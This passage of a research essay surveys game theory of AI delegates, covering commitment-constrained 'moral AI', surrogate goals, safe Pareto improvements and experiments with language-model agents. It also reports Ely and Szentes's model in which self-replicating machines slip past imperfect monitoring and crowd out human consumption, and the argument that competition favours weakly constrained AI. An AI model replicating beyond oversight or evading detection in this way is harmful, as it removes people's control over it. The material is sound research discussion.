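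which is 1/2 in the example. Below that level, everybody defects and gets 1. Two conditional cooperators who meet would gladly cooperate, but neither can tell what the other wants.

### How the constraint creates cooperation

Now suppose 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, and one of them tries the moral AI while everybody else has the unconstrained one. If she meets another conditional cooperator, he sees that she is certain to cooperate, so he cooperates too, and the outcome is worth 5 to her instead of 1. If she meets a selfish person, he defects and she gets 0 instead of 1. Her average gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

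With x as the share of conditional cooperators, the moral AI is worth adopting if

x(R + b − P) > (1 − x)(P − S)

which rearranges to

x > (P − S) / (R + b − S)

This adoption cutoff is 1/5 in the example. When the share of conditional cooperators is between 1/5 and 1/2, the moral AI therefore creates cooperation that could not otherwise occur.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI. Those with an unconstrained AI already cooperate with anyone who has the moral one, so adopting it only changes how other non-adopters behave. As more people adopt it, there are fewer non-adopters to influence, while the risk of meeting a selfish person stays the same. If conditional cooperators are 40 per cent of the population, adoption stops when five eighths of them, or a quarter of the population, use the moral AI.

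### Why adoption ends

Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and defect against everyone, getting 4 whenever they meet a moral AI. When conditional cooperators are 40 per cent of the population, cooperators with the moral AI earn 1.2 on average, cooperators without it earn 1.5, and selfish people earn 1.75. Everyone earns more than the 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people gain most.

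Ao and Wu use the indirect evolutionary approach, in which material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The extra satisfaction that conditional cooperators get from cooperating therefore doesn't help their preferences survive, and the cooperators' share of the population falls.

| Conditional cooperators | Population using moral AI | Conditional cooperators earn | Selfish people earn |
|---|---|---|---|
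| 40% | 25% | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| 30% | 12.5% | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The decline stops at 20 per cent, when nobody uses the moral AI and everybody defects again. Without AI, everybody would have earned 1 from the start and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent. The moral AI, which Ao and Wu call "self-liquidating", thus halves that share without any lasting gain in cooperation.

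The temporary gain could still be large. The model assumes that preferences change more slowly than behaviour, but it assumes no particular rate. If people mostly learn their preferences from their parents, the decline could take generations, and by then people will probably be using different AI systems.

### Removing an option instead of changing a preference

The delegates in earlier sections had different preferences from their principals. The moral AI need not have any preferences, because "moral" means only that it cannot defect. This difference would not matter in the four-outcome game, where an AI that could only play Bottom would lead the other player to choose Right, just as a delegate who prefers Bottom does.

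Restricting what an AI delegate can do is in some ways a better commitment than choosing a delegate with different preferences. Outsiders need to know what the AI can do, but they don't have to work out what it wants. A selfish person also can't fake the commitment as he might fake a blush, because he can't use the moral AI without giving up the chance to defect.

An AI that cannot defect cannot protect its user from defectors. A delegate with a conditional cooperator's preferences would defect against someone it expected to defect, whereas the moral AI cooperates and gets 0. An AI that cooperated only with copies of itself, like the matching programs in program equilibrium, would appeal to selfish people too, because defecting against it yields only 1. The erosion therefore results from the commitment to cooperate unconditionally, and a conditional commitment could avoid it.

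The user's own aims haven't changed either, so she will want to switch to the unconstrained AI as soon as she sees that the other person has one. The commitment works only if she has to choose her AI first and cannot replace it before acting.

### Imperfect constraints and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu examine three changes to the model. In one, each person sees the other's AI only with probability ρ, and the adoption cutoff becomes

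(P − S) / [ρ(R + b − S)]

If people see each other's AI 80 per cent of the time, the cutoff in the example rises from 20 to 25 per cent. The moral AI is less useful when others may not notice it, so people stop using it sooner and more conditional cooperators remain. The formula applies only if visibility is high enough, above 40 per cent in the example.

A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time the user of a moral AI regains the freedom to defect, without the other person knowing. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with her, because a 90 per cent chance of cooperation is enough for them. But she can sometimes defect against an opponent who is probably selfish, which makes the moral AI more attractive. The cutoff falls to 18.75 per cent, so the erosion goes further. This result holds only for small failure rates, below 25 per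 cent in the example.

The remaining change lets people refuse to play after seeing the other person's AI. Suppose both get 0.5 if either refuses. In one equilibrium, everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody would play with them. Everyone earns 3, and conditional cooperators no longer decline.

Other equilibria are less favourable. If 15 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, they might use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people use the unconstrained AI and play only with each other. Conditional cooperators then earn about 0.88 and selfish people about 0.93, so the conditional cooperators' share keeps shrinking even below the original cutoff. They accept the lower earnings because they value mutual cooperation at more than its material payoff. Ao and Wu prove that conditional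 cooperators do not earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, so the right to refuse can at most stop their decline.

### Does competition favour fewer constraints?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents with weak constraints. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will do better whenever it can gain by breaking the law undetected.

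This is right when nobody responds to the constraint. But in a strategic interaction, having fewer options can make others behave better, as when Schelling's buyer binds himself not to pay more. In Ao and Wu's model, the constraint makes the moral AI valuable, and adoption ends only because the population changes.

Their model supports Hendrycks more if the users are firms that care only about profit. Such firms would defect against any AI, so no firm would commit to cooperating, because the commitment wouldn't change what other firms do. Unless firms can refuse to deal with each other or make conditional commitments, demand for the moral AI depends on people who value cooperation for its own sake.

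Another objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy. *The Selfish Machine* argues that buyers may select for traits such as docility and obedience, so even ruthless competition would not necessarily favour selfish AI. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies how well a market can control AI that copies itself. In the model, firms buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. A machine's software uses the first part of its output to make new machines with the same software, and the rest to make goods for people. In the efficient outcome, each machine makes exactly one replacement.

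If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that copy themselves too often can have a price of zero. Firms then gain little by running them, and the efficient outcome is stable. If buyers can't read it at all, these machines multiply, and in the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes prove that this also happens when buyers have a very accurate but imperfect measure of how many copies a machine makes.

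For example, suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies of itself gives a suspicious reading 12.5 per cent of the time, so buyers can eliminate it by destroying all its copies whenever that happens. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious reading only 0.5 per cent of the time. Under the same policy, its numbers are multiplied by 1.01 × 0.995 each generation, which is growth of about 0.5 per cent, so small deviations accumulate.

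The proof relies on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 per cent chance of detecting the machine that makes 1.01 copies, enough to make its numbers shrink. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a response to an earlier draft, suggests other changes that might weaken the result, including rising production costs, better contracts between people and machines, and machines that multiply at each other's expense.

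The moral AI can be a worthwhile commitment even if others often fail to notice it, but the market in Ely and Szentes's model needs perfect visibility because even a tiny reproductive advantage compounds over generations.

### Experiments with artificial delegates

People may behave differently when an artificial agent acts for them. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) reports experiments with a public goods game in which members of an unsuccessful group have a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. In one version, participants had to choose an agent from a small set to play for them. In another, they customised a template agent to follow their own rules. Some groups mixed people and agents, and participants didn't know which were which.

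Delegation made participants more cooperative, possibly because they had to settle on a plan in advance and couldn't respond to a low contribution in anger. If so, delegation could help even when nobody else sees the commitment.

Delegation can also encourage dishonesty. In a 2025 study by Köbis and colleagues, which Ao and Wu describe, people requested more dishonest behaviour when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples instead of instructing each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to follow fully unethical instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect of AI delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question.

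Han and colleagues also describe evidence that participants who always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in repeated games, even among more self-interested people. This differs from Ao and Wu's result, perhaps because a selfish person who will meet the same partners again has more to lose by exploiting them.

Recent experiments also test whether AI agents respond to known commitments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The models consistently defected in the ordinary one-shot games. The study then added arrangements that can make cooperation rational.

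A model could let a mediator act for it, with the mediator's action in every case known in advance. The mediator might cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. With the payoffs above, a player who uses this mediator never gets less than 1. Alternatively, the models could agree on payments that depend on their actions. For instance, if a player who defected against a cooperator had to pay the other player 2, cooperating would be better whatever the other did.

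Mediators and payment contracts produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeating the game worked much less well when partners changed. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under these arrangements. In Ao and Wu's model, by contrast, selection spreads selfish preferences among users.

The results suggest that language models can respond sensibly to a commitment they know about. But the experimenters guaranteed that the mediator would follow its plan, so the models didn't have to decide whether to believe another agent's claims about its own constraints.

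### What an AI agent can prove about itself

Some standards already require AI agents to identify themselves. The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different organisations communicate, uses a file called an Agent Card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* says the card includes the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, means of communication and security requirements. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation gives an agent's name, provider, version, accepted formats and one skill, "Say hi."

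Ao and Wu point out that this kind of disclosure does not certify how an agent will behave. An operator can sign its card. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that the signature ties the contents to a cryptographic key, so others can detect a substituted or altered card. Signing and checking are both optional. A signature could show that a company published the claim "this agent never defects", but not that the claim is true.

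Knowing which model an agent uses would not be enough either. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules that users cannot override, but they also let users adjust much of their models' behaviour. Two companies could therefore give the same model very different instructions for negotiating.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the related problem of identifying and authorizing AI agents. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would examine ways to trace an action to the agent that took it and to the person who gave the agent its permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*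 that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses.

Such records could help a victim prove who was responsible after an agent defected, and the prospect of a penalty might deter some users. But a moral AI has to convince the other side beforehand, which would require evidence that the AI is running the software it claims to run, that this software rules out defection, and that the user can't override it. The user must also have no other way to defect. For example, a company's AI might agree in good faith to share information while an employee withholds the most important files.

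## Surrogate goals: changing what a threat is aimed at

A *surrogate goal* is an extra aim that a principal gives its delegate but doesn't itself care about, such as preventing some harmless event. The delegate responds to threats against this aim exactly as it would to threats against what the principal values, so a threatener can threaten the harmless event instead. If he carries out the threat, the principal loses almost nothing. The moral AI helps its user by making other people cooperate, whereas a principal who uses a surrogate goal wants them to behave as they would have anyway, but to do less damage when bargaining fails.

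Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering.

### Deflecting threats and resisting them

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob may threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her aims so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. Baumann doubts that people could change their aims like this and thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems.

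Suppose Bob demands 10 and loses 5 if he carries out either threat. Alice would lose 100 if she died. She gives in 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the time she refuses because she thinks he is bluffing, but he always carries out the threat when she refuses. The table counts only the losses that mattered to Alice before she changed her goals.

| | Bob's average gain | Alice's average loss |
|---|---|---|
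| **No change** | 5.5 | 37 |
| **Alice adopts the surrogate goal and Bob threatens the sphere** | 5.5 | 7 |
| **Alice ignores all threats and Bob stops making them** | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice ignores all threats and Bob carries one out anyway** | −5 | 100 |

Ignoring threats, as Parfit's drug makes a person do, works better for Alice than a surrogate goal if Bob gives up. But it also takes away Bob's expected gain of 5.5. Baumann warns that threateners may punish people who make themselves immune by harming what those people originally valued, to discourage others from doing the same. A surrogate goal leaves Bob as well off as before, so he has no reason to oppose it. But he can still extort money, and Alice still loses 7 on average.

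### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general version of the idea, in which both sides can change their delegates' instructions. In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert, which turns out to contain oil. Each parliament appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

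| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war in which each loses 3.

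Contracts like those of Fershtman, Judd and Kalai could support a peaceful outcome, but the parliaments would first have to agree on that outcome. Each might expect its own commission to win the desert and so reject an equal division. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, no matter how the delegates would have played the original game.

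In the example, the parliaments forbid their commissions to raise armies. They also tell the commissions to treat the outcome where both make unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, perhaps paying the commissioners accordingly.

| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed commissions act on | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
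| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument that this change is safe depends on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose a *strictly dominated* action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does, and that removing such an action does not affect how they play. This leaves only two actions in the original game, demanding with an army and refraining with an army.

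The second assumption is that delegates play *isomorphic* games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Here the commissions act on the same payoffs as in the shrunken original game, so only the labels differ. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the countries' payoffs are unchanged.

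The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If each commission instead demanded it half the time, the average would rise from 0 to 1.

The change is safe only if the commissions act on the false payoffs. If they knew that two unarmed demands were really worth 1 to each country, both would always make a demand, and a country whose commission would have won the desert for a payoff of 2 would get only 1.

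Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if only one country gave up its army, it would get −5. A parliament could tell its commission to play the new game if the other commission has matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can make any safe Pareto improvement an equilibrium, as long as the default gives each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

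### Would delegates play the two games alike?

The assumption about isomorphic games is the easier one to doubt. Schelling argued that people often coordinate using labels and context that a payoff table leaves out. A commission might find it natural to yield to an army but not to a politician standing in the sand, even if its pay were the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that if context matters, it should be part of the description of the game. The assumption then applies only if the new instructions also preserve the context. This answer is fair, but the added requirement makes safe improvements harder to construct for human delegates.

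The assumption about dominated actions can also fail, because it holds only if the delegates play once and make no further commitments. If the commissions could negotiate a disarmament treaty with each other, going without an army might no longer be a mistake.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are at least consistent. Delegates would satisfy both if each removed the dominated actions from a game and then looked up the remaining game in a book that puts all games with the same structure on the same page. Software that makes choices based only on the payoff table might behave rather like this.

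### Changing only one delegate

Alice adopted a surrogate goal without asking Bob to change anything. In a similar example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from it or refrain, and Robot 2 can control access tightly or leave it open. Each robot also chooses between two projects. The robots' owners prefer different projects, but usually do better if both robots work on the same one.

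By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 controls access tightly. If owner 1 commits Robot 1 to refrain from stealing, Robot 2 does better by allowing free access. Owner 1's payoff is listed first.

| Projects chosen by Robots 1 and 2 | Stealing and tight control | No stealing and free access | Payoff Robot 1 acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 1** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| **1 and 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
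| **2 and 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| **2 and 2** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Both owners gain at least 1 in every row. Robot 2 needs no new instructions, because its owner's payoff rises by exactly 1 whatever the robots choose. Robot 1 has to keep acting on the old payoffs, because under the real ones it would lose less by insisting on Project 1 while Robot 2 worked on Project 2. This smaller loss could change how the robots settle the dispute over projects, and one owner might end up worse off.

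### How hard these improvements are to find

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement under their two assumptions is *NP-complete*, even with two players. A proposed improvement is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. Removing the dominated actions is quick, but it can be slow to fit the remaining game into the original one so that every outcome is at least as good for everybody. This resembles searching for a small network inside a larger one, and it is manageable if only a few actions remain.

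The problem becomes much easier if the delegates can play with *tokens*, which are symbolic choices such as "demand" or "refrain". Each delegate chooses a token, and then they carry out whatever real actions the principals have assigned to that combination. The parliaments could keep the armies and assign mutual restraint, worth 1 each, to the case where both delegates say "demand". With tokens, a strict improvement exists whenever the delegates might otherwise reach an inefficient outcome, and a computer can quickly check whether they might.

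Tokens require closer coordination, however, and they don't suit every game. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The driver who holds his course is admired for risking his life, so a symbolic version might not earn him the same admiration.

### Why a threatener might keep the old target

Bob will threaten the sphere only if he believes that Alice cares about it. If he thinks the change is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before, and Baumann points out that she is then no worse off than if she had never changed. But once she has the new goal, she would rather keep it secret, because telling people invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. If the delegate is an AI, a threatener might be able to verify its goal by running a faithful simulation of it,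 or the developer could build in the goal from the start. The difficulty is the same as with the moral AI, whose user has to prove what software is running.

Bob must also have no reason to prefer the old target. If carrying out the threat against the sphere cost him 8 instead of 5, he would gain only 4.6 from making it, less than the 5.5 he gains from threatening Alice's life. If it cost him 2, he would switch and gain 6.4, but the lower cost could also attract new threateners. Someone who faced an additional cost of 6 for making any threat would previously have left Alice alone, but would now find it worthwhile to threaten the sphere.

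Alice may not know which of these cases she faces. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) considers a threatener who has private information about how much carrying out each threat would harm him, for instance by damaging his reputation. It is then hard to ensure that threats target the surrogate goal without also making them more or less attractive to him.

One remedy is to give in slightly less often to threats against the original target. If Alice yielded to death threats 63 per cent of the time instead of 70, Bob would gain only 4.45 from them, so he would threaten the sphere even if doing so reduced his payoff by 8. But Alice would also give in less often to a threatener who had never heard of the sphere, and her average loss from his threats would rise from 37 to 43.3.

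Bob might instead threaten both targets at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal open-ended, so that Alice minds a bigger sphere more. Bob can then raise the stakes without threatening her life. Baumann also notes that a death threat against Alice puts pressure on her relatives too. If each of them had adopted a different surrogate goal, Bob might go back to death threats to pressure the whole family at once. They could coordinate their goals, but Baumann has no clear solution for getting many people to do so.

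### Side effects of caring about a sphere

A delegate with a surrogate goal might waste resources on it when nobody is making a threat. Baumann's example reduces this risk because the sphere is so specific that one would hardly ever occur naturally. Alternatively, the delegate could care about spheres only if someone makes them to carry out a threat. It would then need a test to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. Anyone who found a gap in the test could exploit it.

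Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that such a change would not last. An agent that truly cares about spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them so that nobody threatens them. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to making no further changes. An updateless agent could keep its original goals and adopt a policy of responding to threats about spheres as if it cared about them. This seems the better answer, but a threatener would then have to verify a policy instead of a preference.

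### Agreeing on one improvement

There is often more than one safe improvement. With tokens, the parliaments could replace war with an equal outcome or with one in which Aliceland always gets the desert. The second is also safe, since Bobbesia would get 0 instead of −3. But Bobbesia would prefer an arrangement in which it always gets the desert. If the two cannot agree, they return to the original game and the risk of war.

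DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for players who delegate to programs. Each program has a default way of playing and may be able to "renegotiate", meaning switch to a better outcome if the defaults would clash. They show that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them, without the players agreeing on a particular improvement in advance.

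In the earlier example of two people dividing 10, that guarantee would give each person 2 instead of nothing when both commit to demanding 8. But demanding 8 would then never do worse than being flexible, so both might always demand 8 and get 2, less than the 3.2 they averaged before. Making conflict less harmful therefore helps reliably only if it doesn't encourage conflict, which is why the commissions had to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war.

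In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) preserve the players' fear of conflict without false payoffs by having them make an actual payment if they conflict. In their version of Chicken, the drivers get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The drivers play with tokens and never crash. If both choose "dare", they pay a total of 24 to an outside investor, which leaves them with the same −9 each. Before playing, they sell the investor the right to that payment and split the proceeds.

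An investor who expects each driver to dare a sixth of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, the drivers' combined average rises from about 5.33 to 6, the most they could achieve together. The drivers don't have to estimate the chance of a clash, because the investor takes on that risk. The investor must be unable to influence play, since he profits when both dare. The drivers also must not learn anything about each other from the price, so someone could hold the money until they have played.

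Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other, or commit to destroying some of their own money, made safe improvements with tokens more common and more valuable. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. Improvements based on false payoffs tended to be easier to agree on.

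*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that the players can verify after the game, such as disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. Verification afterwards cannot undo an invasion, so something must also deter players from breaking the promise.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to anyone who decides which game others will play. A market designer, for example, could sometimes show that one set of rules is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the traders will reach.

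### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it.

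The model's only choice was whether to give in. The researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The simplest way to give the model the surrogate goal was to explain it in a prompt. Another was *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on examples of the desired responses.

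A third method used three steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, and if so, rewrote it as the ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less likely to give in. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not affect the model's behaviour in these scenarios. The last column gives rough averages.

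| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour without threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10 if not |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on tests of general ability, while the simple prompt made some models noticeably worse. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. With this method, however, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

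The researchers had to adjust the prompts before they could run their tests because of how the models ordinarily responded to threats. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

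These results suggest that giving a delegate a surrogate goal is feasible in simple cases. The experiment did not include a threatener who had to decide whether to believe in the goal and which target to choose. The researchers expect more complicated threats to be harder to match. A business threatened with negative advertisements can run positive ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response would be when a rival threatens to burn its own money.
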